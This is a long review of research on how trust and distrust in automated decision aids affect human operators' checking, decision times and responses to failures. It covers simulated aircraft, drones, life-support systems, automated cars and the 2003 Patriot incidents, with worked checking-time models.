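Wrong advice can mislead trained operators too. In an experiment Sarter and Schroeder published in 2001, pilots dealt with ice building up on a simulated aircraft. One aid showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and the other also showed what to do about it. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, mostly because they followed the advice even though the aircraft's movement contradicted it. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid also recommended an action.

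Manzey and colleagues studied 56 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system. One aid diagnosed faults, a second also listed the repair steps, and a third carried them out once the student approved. How much the aid did affected its benefits but not the students' tendency to accept a diagnosis without fully checking it. This pattern may differ from the targeting results because all three aids offered a diagnosis, so a wrong one could mislead any of their users at the same point.

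The life-support task also shows how much work checking takes. To verify a diagnosis, students usually had to open two to four readings, each of which stayed on the screen for only 10 seconds. In an earlier experiment with a version of this task, Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found that people spent more time on such checks when the aid would act unless they vetoed it than when it left the repair to them. A veto rule might therefore encourage checking, but Manzey and colleagues note that the veto came with a fixed time interval, which put the groups under different time pressure, and that practice also affected the results.

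### Fast advice and accurate advice

Machines often need time to reach a good answer, so a designer may have to choose between early advice and accurate advice. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, tested this choice with 17 people whose average age was 24. Participants wore a virtual reality headset and watched a simulated drone fly over dark terrain, but did not steer it. A marker appeared over each object on the ground for 2.5 seconds, and participants had to press a button for "target" or "non-target" before the marker disappeared.

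The colour of the marker showed the AI's assessment. A fast AI answered immediately and was right 78% of the time. A slow one was right 90% of the time but took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds to answer, which left participants 1.6 to 0.9 seconds to use its advice.

| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the advice | 78% | 90% |
| Participants' accuracy with correct advice | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Participants' accuracy with wrong advice | 50.2% | 61.1% |

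At these rates, participants would be right about 79% of the time with the fast AI and 87% with the slow one. The slow AI therefore gave better results even with a tight deadline, although participants would have done slightly better by accepting all its advice.

Participants followed wrong advice from the fast AI more often than wrong advice from the slow AI. Baker and colleagues explain that the slow AI's delay let people form their own view first, so they hesitated when the advice contradicted it. They attribute the errors with the fast AI to "blind compliance", but that is too strong. With only two possible answers, people who complied blindly would have been wrong every time the AI was, and these participants were right half the time.

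The paper does not report how long participants took to answer, so the hesitation is an inference. The main hint comes from their brain recordings. A program that tried to read the right answer from these recordings mostly worked best on answers given within about 0.8 seconds with the fast AI, but needed to include later answers with the slow AI.

Speed and reliability also changed together, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. Still, the aircraft experiments suggest that operators comply more with a more reliable aid, and here they complied less with the more reliable one when it was wrong, which points to the delay as the cause. The evidence is thin, however, because a 90% reliable AI gives only about 15 wrong recommendations in 150 trials. The paper also describes its design inconsistently, in one place as three blocks with each AI, all under high workload, and in another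 as six blocks that alternated between low and high workload.

Other experiments support the idea that people should judge first. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, had people screen luggage X-rays for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Time pressure worsened their decisions, and an aid could reduce this effect only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. People with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

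Operators may be especially likely to follow early advice when time is short. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), people were most likely to follow a face-recognition system's decisions under the greatest time pressure. They did not accept significantly more of its errors, but the system made so few that the experiment could easily have missed an increase.

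An operator who judges first makes the whole decision before seeing any advice, so the advice can add time but cannot save any. Showing the advice only when it differs from the operator's answer can limit the extra time. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) tested this arrangement. When the AI was right, its advice differed from people's answers in only 10.6% of cases, so they seldom had to reconsider. People kept 84% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong, but they also kept 41% of their wrong answers when the advice was right. Overall, they did not perform significantly better than people who saw the advice every time.

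## How distrust adds checking time

Distrust slows a decision only if the operator acts on it, for example by opening the radar data before approving a recommendation.

### What distrustful operators do

The most direct response to distrust is to check the advice against raw data. If a drone reports an armed vehicle, the operator opens the video feed, finds the vehicle and looks for the weapon.

An operator can also keep looking at the same screen but want more evidence before accepting the advice. The race model represents this as a higher threshold, which van Maanen and colleagues found when advice was labelled as coming from an AI. *A race to belief* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) found instead that 102 Colombian students' preference for an AI or a human adviser was reflected in how fast evidence built up, not in how cautious they were. But the students only indicated whom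 they would trust in 30 imagined situations and had no recommendation to approve or reject, so the result has little bearing on supervisors.

Some operators read the aid's advice and then redo the whole task by hand. Operators who no longer trust the aid at all may not read its advice, and are then no slower than someone working without an aid.

Closer monitoring of one system mostly takes time from other tasks. Suppose a supervisor looks at a trusted drone for 2 seconds in every 20, or 10% of the time. After a fault, the supervisor looks at it for 2 seconds in every 5, or 40% of the time, which leaves 60% for other tasks instead of 90%. This lost time would not appear in a log of decisions about that drone. Those decisions might even be faster, because the supervisor is more often looking at the drone when something happens.

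Strong distrust can also shorten decisions. An operator who no longer believes an alarm may silence it within a second, or may not respond at all, which leaves no decision time to record.

### A simple model of checking

If a decision sometimes includes a check, its average length is

mean time = base time + probability of checking × time per check

The base time covers everything except the check. Suppose it is 10 seconds, a check takes 15 seconds, and the operator checks 20% of recommendations. The mean decision time is 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 13 seconds. If distrust raises the share checked to 46%, the mean becomes 10 + 0.46 × 15 = 16.9 seconds, which is 30% longer.

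Other changes can produce the same mean. The table compares them, using the 22-second deadline from the earlier examples.

| Situation | Base time (seconds) | Share checked | Time per check (seconds) | Mean time (seconds) | Decisions after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 10 | 20% | 15 | 13.0 | 20% |
| More frequent checks | 10 | 46% | 15 | 16.9 | 46% |
| Longer checks | 10 | 20% | 34.5 | 16.9 | 20% |
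| Harder decisions | 13.9 | 20% | 15 | 16.9 | 20% |

When checks become more frequent, the mean decision time rises by 30% to 16.9 seconds. Each decision takes 10 seconds without a check or 25 seconds with one, and every decision with a check comes too late, so the share of late decisions more than doubles. When longer checks or harder decisions raise the mean by the same amount, the share of late decisions does not change.

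The percentage also depends on how often operators checked before. An operator who never checked and now checks 20% of recommendations goes from 10 seconds to 13, again an increase of 30%.

The model assumes that checked and unchecked cases are otherwise alike. In practice, operators probably check the harder cases, which would take longer anyway. If so, comparing checked and unchecked decisions in a log will overestimate the time per check.

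### The claim about air defence

Distrust reportedly lengthens air-defence decisions by at least 30%. This figure is hard to trace to a published experiment with a known design, so it is an estimate rather than an established measurement.

An increase of that size is plausible. In the example above, checking only has to rise from 20% to 46%, and air-defence crews have good reasons to check, such as the false targets that appeared on Patriot screens.

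The words "at least" are harder to defend, because the delay must depend on how long a check takes. If a check takes 3 seconds, going from checking 20% of tracks to checking all of them raises the mean decision time from 10.6 seconds to 13. That is an increase of 23%, the most that extra checking could add in this case, and it is less than 30%.

A deadline also limits the delay. In Patriot's automatic mode, the operator has about 15 seconds to veto a launch, so an operator who takes 30% longer to decide can still veto in time only if the decision usually takes no more than about 11.5 seconds. A crew that usually needs 13 seconds would need 16.9, and the missile would already have launched. The log would then contain no veto from which to measure the delay.

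### Failures and first impressions

People usually start to distrust a machine because it has failed. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) followed this process one decision at a time in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Their 75 participants, with an average age of 23, had to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, helped by an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. In each of 40 trials, they chose between two pictures, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether that choice was right, and then rated their trust in the aid.

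The machine's failures lowered trust more than its successes raised it. Failures lowered trust further when the participant's final answer was also wrong, and successes raised it further when the participant had first chosen the wrong picture. People therefore seem to judge a machine partly by what happened afterwards and by how well they did themselves. An operator who catches a machine's error in time may lose less trust in it than one who learns of the same error from an accident report.

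An early failure probably matters more than a late one, because the operator has seen few other recommendations to judge the machine by. A machine that makes its first error on its second recommendation has been right half the time so far, while one that makes its first error on its fiftieth has been right 98% of the time. The two machines may be equally reliable in the long run, but the operator has more reason to check the first.

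A distrustful operator who checks every recommendation will see the machine get many of them right, and can gradually check less. If the operator switches the machine off instead, they see no more successes, so the distrust may last even if engineers have fixed the fault.

Errors on easy tasks can also reduce trust more than errors on hard ones. People notice such errors more readily, according to Zhang and colleagues' review of earlier work. A supervisor who sees a drone mistake a bus for a tank may start to doubt what it reports about distant vehicles, even though the two tasks may use different parts of the software.

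### False alarms and misses

A warning system can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. In two experiments published in 2006, Dixon and Wickens had people fly a simulated drone while searching for targets and monitoring the drone's systems. False alarms mainly reduced compliance with alerts, while misses mainly reduced reliance on the warning system when it was silent.

The two effects are partly linked. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and they hurt performance more than misses did. One possible reason is that operators can hardly overlook a false alarm but may never find out about a miss.

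Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested this explanation by making false alarms and misses equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored a simulated drone using a collision-avoidance aid that was prone to one or the other. Both kinds of error lowered trust by a similar amount. Participants complied less with the aid that gave false alarms and relied less on the one that missed dangers.

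*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a 2021 experiment with an automated target-recognition system whose overall reliability stayed constant, also found that trust was about the same for low and high false-alarm rates. Telling participants the false-alarm rate raised their trust, perhaps because they no longer had to work it out from the system's mistakes.

A single trust score can't show where an operator will lose time. After false alarms, operators are likely to lose time checking whether an alert is real. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, notes that operators whose system often gives false alarms take longer to respond, if they respond at all. After misses, operators may answer alerts promptly but keep checking the raw data between them, which slows their other work. An experimenter who times only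 responses to alerts would miss this slowdown.

Jackson and colleagues measured how often people complied and relied, which shows where a delay is likely but not how long it lasts.

### One bad machine among several

When one of four drones has a fault, the operator may start checking only that drone more often, or all four. Suppose each drone needs one decision, and the times are those in the checking model. The four decisions normally take 4 × 13 = 52 seconds on average. If the operator checks only the faulty drone more often, they take 55.9 seconds, which is 7.5% longer. If the operator doubts all four and checks each of them more often, they take 67.6 seconds, which is 30% longer.

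Researchers call this spread the pull-down or contagion effect. In a 2009 experiment by Keller and Rice, errors by an unreliable aid lowered trust in reliable ones. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which Joseph Lyons and colleagues looked for the effect in 13 experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired. Each pilot flew six missions in a cockpit simulator with four drones. In four of the missions, one drone made an error.

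In the test Mator and Piper describe in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, the faulty drone fell behind in the formation and then corrected itself. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the problem before a controller told them about it over the headset. At the end of each mission, they picked one drone to strike a ground target, then rated their trust in each drone and how mentally demanding it had been to work with.

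The pilots' trust in the reliable drones did not fall significantly. The pilots reported more workload from the unreliable drone than from the others, as one would expect if they watched it more closely. Higher trust in a drone was also associated with lower workload. This could be because pilots put less effort into supervising a drone they trust, or because they trust a drone more when it is easy to supervise.

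In Jackson's (2026) *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, participants monitored two drones flying to their destinations while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, participants trusted and used the other less, even though it worked perfectly.

Expertise may explain the difference, since fighter pilots are used to judging wingmen individually. The type of error may also have mattered, because a drone that lags behind and catches up gives less reason to doubt the rest of the fleet than one that is right only 60% of the time, as in Jackson's low-reliability condition. With 13 pilots, Lyons and colleagues could easily have missed a modest spread of distrust from one drone to the others. Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to replicate the result.

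Distrust of one drone can reasonably spread to others. If four drones run the same software, a software fault in one is evidence about the other three, but a cracked camera lens is not. Operators can calibrate their trust only if they know which kind of fault occurred.

### Self-confidence and high load

Low self-confidence usually makes people doubt a machine less. In a simulated warehouse job, Patton found that people used automation more when they trusted it more and were less confident in themselves. According to *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024), recent research suggests that more confident people may match their trust better to what the automation can do. Low self-confidence could still lengthen a check if an operator who is unsure how to read a radar track looks at it twice.

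High load has mixed effects. For *In Automation We Trust?*, Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016) asked 126 undergraduates to pick the safest of three routes for a military convoy. The automated aid, a map of past bomb sites and enemy areas, pointed to one route, while an intelligence officer in a 30-second video recommended another. The students made this one choice in an online survey, then rated their trust in both sources, their workload and the risk.

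Students who rated their workload one standard deviation higher trusted the map about a quarter of a standard deviation less, on average (β = −0.25, p = 0.005). Pearson and colleagues suggest that busy people have less capacity to work out whether an automated tool deserves trust.

That explanation is possible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Pearson and colleagues did not vary the workload, so distrusting the map may have made the choice feel harder to students. The workload scores were also unreliable, because answers to different NASA-TLX questions agreed poorly (Cronbach's alpha = 0.49; researchers usually want at least 0.7). The paper reports no decision times, so it offers no evidence that lower trust slowed anyone down.

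*Leading the Convoy* compared the students with 29 special-operations personnel, whose average age was 38. The military participants were more likely to choose the route that neither source had recommended (p = 0.011). They also reported less workload, with a mean of 32 compared with 46 for the students, so high workload can't be the only reason people set advice aside. The military participants may have preferred the third route because of their experience.

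Pearson and colleagues cite a finding by Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004) that people relied more on automation when their workload was higher. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), when a task gets harder, people may depend more on a machine because they need the help, or less because the machine makes more visible mistakes.

Patton reviewed earlier research and found that trust and use are not strongly correlated. An overloaded operator may therefore trust a machine less and still check it less, because there is no time. In that case, distrust adds nothing to decision time, and the operator approves advice they would rather have checked.

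### When checking is worth the time

Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations and the operator picks which ones to check at random. Raising the share checked from 20% to 46% adds 26 checks, which take 390 seconds in all. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong and checking a wrong one always reveals the error, the operator catches 1.3 more errors on average, or one for every 300 seconds of extra checking. If 20% are wrong, the operator catches 5.2 more, or one for every 75 seconds.

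Whether 300 seconds is too long depends on how much harm an error would do. The time is worth spending if an error would mean shooting down a friendly aircraft, but not if it would only send a survey drone over the wrong field. Operators can also do better than random checks by picking the cases in which the machine is most likely to be wrong. A good reason for distrust helps them pick. For example, an operator who knows that a sensor fails in rain can check it only when it rains.

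However, a check that finishes after the deadline is too late for a veto, and distrust also leads people to reject good advice. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, a 2024 experiment on matching faces, participants who trusted the recognition system accepted more of its errors but still gained more accuracy from it than those who didn't. The system was right often enough that doubting it caused more mistakes than it prevented.

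Choosing wrongly between a machine's instruction and a person's can be fatal. Pearson and colleagues describe the 2002 collision of a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane. The cargo crew followed an automatic instruction to descend. The passenger jet's crew received an automatic instruction to climb, but followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Checking the automatic instruction against a human source did not help, because the controller did not know what the cargo plane was doing.

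### Separating distrust from other causes

An unreliable machine can slow people down even if their trust in it doesn't change. In the aircraft experiment by Strickland and colleagues, correct answers took 2.08 seconds when the advice was right and 2.48 when it was wrong. If those times stayed the same, the mean would be about 2.12 seconds with an aid that was right 90% of the time and about 2.24 with one that was right 60% of the time. The second mean is about 6% longer only because the advice would disagree with the screen more often.

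Difficult cases can slow decisions more than poor advice does. In the first experiment by Zhang and colleagues, harder shapes slowed students by 0.95 standard deviations, while the aid that was right half the time slowed them by 0.29 compared with working alone. If a machine fails mostly on hard cases, decisions will be slow wherever the machine is unreliable, and an analyst reading the log could easily blame distrust rather than difficulty.

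Risk is another possible cause. A careful operator may check a machine they trust before firing a missile, because even a small chance of error is too much. In the convoy experiment, students who saw more risk trusted the officer more, but their trust in the map was no different. People also decide more slowly when an aid shows low confidence in its advice, which may be what its designers want.

To isolate distrust, an experimenter has to change people's expectations without changing the machine. In a simulated warehouse task that Zhang and colleagues describe, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told participants that the automation was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, although it was right 75% of the time for every group. Participants who were told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, and those who were told 90% judged it more accurately.

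An experiment on checking time could build on this as follows:

1. Tell one group that the machine is 60% reliable and another that it is 90% reliable, and ask both to rate their trust before the test begins.
2. Give both groups the same recommendations in the same order, with the same errors.
3. Vary difficulty, stakes and the machine's real error rate separately within each group.
4. Keep the raw data in a closed window, so that the computer records when each check starts and ends.
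5. Include decisions without advice, to find out whether one group is simply slower.
6. Set a deadline and count late decisions as well as averaging the times.

If the group with lower expectations opens the window more often, all else being equal, distrust is the likely cause. If hard cases take longer in both groups even when nobody opens the window, difficulty is adding to the base time. The experimenter also has to measure trust again during the test, because participants will learn how reliable the machine is and the two groups' levels of trust will become more similar.

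Trained operators are hard to recruit, so an experimenter might want each one to work with two machines, one described as reliable and the other as unreliable. That would halve the number of operators needed, but if doubts about one machine spread to the other, the comparison would underestimate how much checking time distrust adds.

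## How excessive trust delays the response to failures

A supervisor who trusts a drone checks fewer of its recommendations and so approves them sooner. The supervisor probably also looks at the drone less often between recommendations, and may take longer to notice a failure. In the invented example below, a decision takes 10 seconds without a check and 25 with one, as in the checking model. Each look at the drone lasts 2 seconds, and the drone can fail at any moment.

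| | Cautious operator | Trusting operator |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations checked | 20% | None |
| Mean approval time (seconds) | 13 | 10 |
| A look begins every | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Mean time to notice a failure (seconds) | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Longest time to notice a failure (seconds) | 3 | 18 |

For the trusting operator, 90% of failures start in the 18-second gap between looks, and the next look is then 9 seconds away on average. The mean delay is therefore 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 seconds. Trust saves this operator 3 seconds per approval but adds 7.2 seconds to the mean delay when the drone fails. The added delay could be longer, because the example assumes that anyone who looks at a failed drone sees at once that something is wrong.

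### Complacency, automation bias and being out of the loop

Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little. It delays the response to a failure mainly because the operator takes longer to notice it. A missed failure doesn't prove that an operator was complacent, since even a cautious operator looks away for 3 seconds at a time. Before calling an operator complacent, researchers have to work out how much monitoring would have been enough, which may be very little for a machine that hardly ever fails.

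Automation bias is the tendency to base decisions on a machine's advice instead of all the available information. It can lead to a commission error, in which the operator follows wrong advice. The two problems overlap when an operator accepts advice without checking it.

Operators can also lose situation awareness. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) uses Mica Endsley's definition of this term: perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A supervisor outside the control loop can lose track of these things. They may then notice an alarm promptly but need several more seconds to understand it.

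### When a reliable aid fails for the first time

In their 2012 life-support experiments, Manzey and colleagues measured how much an aid helped and how much it hurt performance when it failed. In the first experiment, the 56 students were split into four groups of 14. Three groups each used one of the three aids, and the fourth worked without one. The aids correctly diagnosed six faults in each of three 40-minute blocks, then misdiagnosed one extra fault at the end of the third. The times in the table run from the alarm to the correct repair order and cover only the faults that the aids diagnosed correctly.

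| What the aid did | Mean time to identify a fault (seconds) | Students who got the extra fault wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed the fault | 28.3 | 6 of 14 |
| Also listed the repair steps | 28.5 | 7 of 14 |
| Also carried out the repair once approved | 20.9 | 5 of 14 |
| No aid | Longer than with an aid | 1 of 14 |

While the aids were right, students who had one identified almost every fault correctly, compared with 91% for students without one. The students with an aid also reported less workload.

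Students whose aid carried out repairs were over 7 seconds faster. All three aids gave the same diagnoses, so better advice can't explain the difference. Manzey and colleagues conclude that the students with this aid accepted the diagnosis sooner. These students also skipped more of the checking steps on the most complex faults. Part of the difference may be the time needed to act, because the other students had to pick a repair order from a menu.

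Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it spent about the usual time. A record of opened readings can therefore overstate how much checking took place.

In the last block, all students worked without an aid. Those who had used the first two aids controlled the oxygen level better than they had at the start, but those whose aid had carried out the repairs did slightly worse. All three groups diagnosed faults faster than at the start, so any loss of skill was limited to work the machine had done for them.

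In the second experiment, 88 students used the aid that carried out repairs. Half saw it make a wrong diagnosis at the beginning, and all saw it make one at the end. Of the 44 students who saw the early failure, 2 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44. Almost all of this difference came from students who worked for 30 minutes (0 of 22 versus 6 of 22). Among those who worked for two hours, 2 of 22 followed it versus 3 of 22, so the protective effect of seeing an early failure may wear off.

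The early failure still affected checking over the two hours. Students who had seen it opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. Their trust fell sharply after the failure and recovered slowly, but they went on checking as before, so anyone looking only at the trust ratings would have thought the effect was fading.

Eleven students in this experiment followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking but not seeing". Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

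### Takeover times in automated cars

Much of the evidence on how fast people respond when a machine reaches its limits comes from automated driving. Some cars allow the driver to look away from the road, but issue a request to take over when the automation can't continue. Takeover time runs from this request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver intervenes. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) counts only a deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way, so just putting a hand on the wheel doesn't count.

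*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest meta-analysis, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies' 520 mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang and colleagues still cite this average in their review of 100 articles.

Drivers took longer to take over when they were doing another task, especially one that occupied their hands. Using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds on average, while a visual task that left the hands free added 0.29. Much of the delay may therefore come from putting the device down rather than deciding what to do. Drivers were also 1.00 second faster on their second takeover.

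Takeover times can be different in real cars. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, but many of the drivers were probably trained test drivers who were watching the road.

The mean takeover time is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give, because collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, as Martens and Zhang point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020). In the studies where Liang and colleagues could calculate the difference, the recommended warning was on average 6 seconds longer than the takeover. But drivers may mistake a warning that comes far too early for a false alarm.

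Takeover times are also a poor measure of complacency. Only 34 of the 520 mean takeover times came from conditions without a takeover request, so nearly all of them measure the response to an alarm rather than the time needed to notice a silent failure. When Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same studies, a request made drivers 0.58 seconds faster on average. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a much larger effect, with alerts reducing takeover time by 64.7%.

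Alarms can also come too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (September 2025) describes tests of two real cars in situations that made them leave their lane. On average, one issued a takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who waited for the request and then took 2.72 seconds to take over would by then have been out of the lane for more than 2 seconds.

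Drivers do not regain situation awareness as soon as they take the wheel. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 road study in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they looked at the road as much as in normal driving.

One study suggests that complacency is not inevitable. Eight professional driving assessors rode in the back of a car that seemed to drive itself in traffic jams but had a hidden driver. They were allowed to look away and could ask for control, but they generally kept monitoring the traffic. But the rides were short, and the assessors had to describe their thoughts aloud, which may have helped keep them attentive.

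### Does trust slow a takeover?

Earlier studies have had mixed results on whether trust slows takeovers. In a 2013 experiment by Helldin and colleagues, drivers who could see how uncertain the car was trusted it less and took over faster. Manchon and colleagues later found no reliable effect of initial trust on takeover time.

*From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025) describes a simulator experiment in which 26 students took over four times while doing a search task on a tablet. Students reported more trust after the first few takeovers, and those with higher trust tended to do more of the tablet task. Takeover times did not change significantly, and students who began with high trust took over about as quickly as those who began with low trust.

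The experiment can't rule out a modest delay. The last takeover could have been anywhere from 0.21 seconds faster to 0.47 seconds slower than the first (90% confidence interval). Practice usually makes drivers faster, which could have hidden a delay caused by growing trust. The students also heard an alarm and had instructions to respond as quickly as possible, so they did little monitoring that trust could have reduced.

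*From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, a January 2026 study of young men, found that they responded to hazards fastest when driving manually. In semi-automated driving, those who were more trusting of other people reacted more slowly. But these men had also started with less trust in the automation, so the result is not direct evidence that trusting a machine slows people down.

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) reports a simulator experiment in which participants trusted the car less, monitored it more and took over more often when the drive was riskier. The risk itself could have caused all three changes. Overall, the evidence that trusting people monitor less is stronger than the evidence that they respond more slowly once an alarm sounds.

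### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot friendly-fire incidents are often cited as examples of too much trust in automation. The British military's 2004 report on the loss of a Tornado jet found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not respond to the system's identification query. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The report listed the system's classification criteria and the crew's training among the contributing factors.

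Hawley and colleagues, writing for the US Army Research Laboratory, likewise attribute Patriot's friendly-fire engagements to misclassified tracks. They note that Patriot had also shot down ballistic missiles in automatic mode in both Gulf wars. These successes could have given crews good reason to trust the system against missiles, but they were little evidence of how well it could recognise friendly aircraft.

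The idea that the crews trusted Patriot too much is a later interpretation. It fits with a crew having acted on a wrong classification, but nobody measured the crews' trust. Hawley and colleagues draw on earlier research to describe loss of situation awareness and skill as general problems of supervisory control, not as findings about these crews.

In the Tornado case, the missing identification reply also made the machine's error look correct. A suspicious crew that checked for a reply would have found another reason to fire. The crew's decision may have been automation bias, but it could equally have been a reasonable response to bad information. Because the crew decided to fire, the case can't be explained as a veto that came too late.

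### Time pressure and the use of automation

Crew members with little time may rely on automation whether or not they trust it. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested this idea in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, a paper from the late 2000s. They analysed data from 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who assigned missiles to missions. Participants could do this by hand or ask the computer for a plan that obeyed the fixed rules but was usually not the best one.

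Each participant completed two 5-minute scenarios. In the high-pressure scenario, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after 3.5 minutes, leaving 1.5 minutes to replan. The odds of using the automation more often were about twice as high in this scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Doubling the odds would raise a 50% chance of asking for help to 67%. Neither overall performance nor participants' sequences of actions differed significantly.

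Time pressure may not be the only reason for the increase, because the new orders also gave participants a second plan to make, and so another occasion to ask for help. But time pressure does seem to contribute, since people in the 2025 face-matching experiment also followed a system's decisions most when the time pressure was greatest.

Using automation more is also different from trusting it too much. The computer's plans always obeyed the fixed rules, so nobody had to catch a serious error. The participant with the best result under high pressure trusted the algorithm, asked it for a new plan and then improved the plan by changing two assignments. Several others said afterwards that they should have used the automation but had felt too pressured to think of it. Some refused to use it because they expected to do better by hand. Boussemart and colleagues caution that trained Navy planners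 might behave differently.

### Why fast approval is a poor target

If designers judge a system only by how fast operators approve its recommendations, the trusting operator in the first example looks better than the cautious one, at 10 seconds versus 13. But if a failure leaves 15 seconds to act and takes 5 seconds to correct once noticed, the cautious operator always corrects it in time. The trusting operator is too late in the 40% of failures that they take more than 10 seconds to notice, and the approval times would not show these late corrections.

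The students who caught the wrong diagnosis slowed down when the machine was wrong. A target that rewards speed on every recommendation would also discourage operators from doing this.

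## How the presentation of information changes decision time

The students in the life-support experiments had to open several readings and compare them with the aid's proposal to catch the wrong diagnosis. A display can shorten this work by putting the evidence next to the recommendation. But operators then have more to read for every decision, even when they would not have checked the recommendation.

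Whether a display of the machine's reasons saves time depends on how often operators check. In the checking model, a decision takes 10 seconds and a check adds 15. Suppose the display shortens a check to 5 seconds but adds 1 second of reading to every decision.

| Share checked | Mean time without reasons (seconds) | Mean time with reasons (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.75 | 11.25 |
| 20% | 13.0 | 12.0 |
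| 46% | 16.9 | 13.3 |

The two displays have the same mean decision time when operators check 10% of recommendations. Showing reasons also shortens checked decisions from 25 seconds to 16, within the 22-second deadline used earlier. Operators may check more often when checks are easier. If the share of recommendations they check rises from 20% to 50%, the mean decision time with reasons is 13.5 seconds, slightly longer than the original 13, but operators catch more errors.

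### Goals, reasons and projected outcomes

The US Army Research Laboratory report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts the information a display can show into three levels, based on Endsley's definition of situation awareness. Designers can use these levels to decide what to include.

The table applies the levels to an invented display, using elements that Chen and colleagues describe. A planning program recommends sending drone 2 to inspect a bridge, although drone 1 is closer.

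| Level | Question | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1: goals and actions | What is the machine trying to do? | The bridge marked as the target, drone 2's fuel and speed, and its route as a dashed line that turns solid after approval |
| 2: reasons | Why does it propose this? | Drone 1 has no thermal camera, and the direct route crosses a no-fly zone |
| 3: projected outcomes | What will probably happen? | Arrival in 6 minutes, with a wide band around the last part of the route because the wind there is uncertain |

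With level 1 alone, the operator may wonder why the closer drone is staying behind and has to look up both drones' equipment to find out. Level 2 shows the reason on the same screen. With level 3, the operator doesn't have to work out the arrival time either.

An operator doesn't always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an urgent case the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough, although in Endsley's account people must perceive and understand a situation before they can project what will happen. Skipping the reasons saves reading time but leaves the operator with less to check the recommendation against.

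Chen and colleagues expect transparency to lower trust, rather than raise it, if the display reveals that the machine is unreliable. They also expect more information to increase workload, because operators have to read and process it. Calculating outcomes for the operator can offset part of this extra workload, and so can combining several pieces of information in one graphic.

### Several values in one shape

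A configural display combines several values into one shape, so the operator can see how they relate without reading each one. Suppose a four-cornered figure represents each drone, and the distances from its centre to its four corners show battery level, signal strength, sensor quality and remaining range. A healthy drone appears as a regular diamond. If the battery runs low, the battery corner moves inwards and the diamond becomes lopsided.

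A table of four values for each of four drones contains 16 numbers. At half a second per number, reading it takes 8 seconds. If the display instead draws each drone's values as the corners of a shape, glancing at the four shapes for half a second each takes 2 seconds. These invented figures are a best case for the shapes, because the operator still has to work out which corner has moved and what to do about it. It is also hard to tell from a shape whether a battery is at 34% or 38%. Christopher Wickens and Melody Carswell described this trade-off in 1995 as the proximity compatibility principle, under which displays should place values close together, or merge them, when the task requires people to combine them.

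In a design by Kilgore and Voshell that Chen and colleagues describe, the drones that can reach a target soonest have the largest icons, and each icon's opacity shows how well the drone suits the mission. The operator can see at a glance why the planner passed over a nearby drone.

Combining too much information makes a display hard to learn. Another design combines five kinds of evidence about risk and trust in a single icon. Chen and colleagues warn that it has too many combinations to remember, and that icons with different meanings may look nearly identical.

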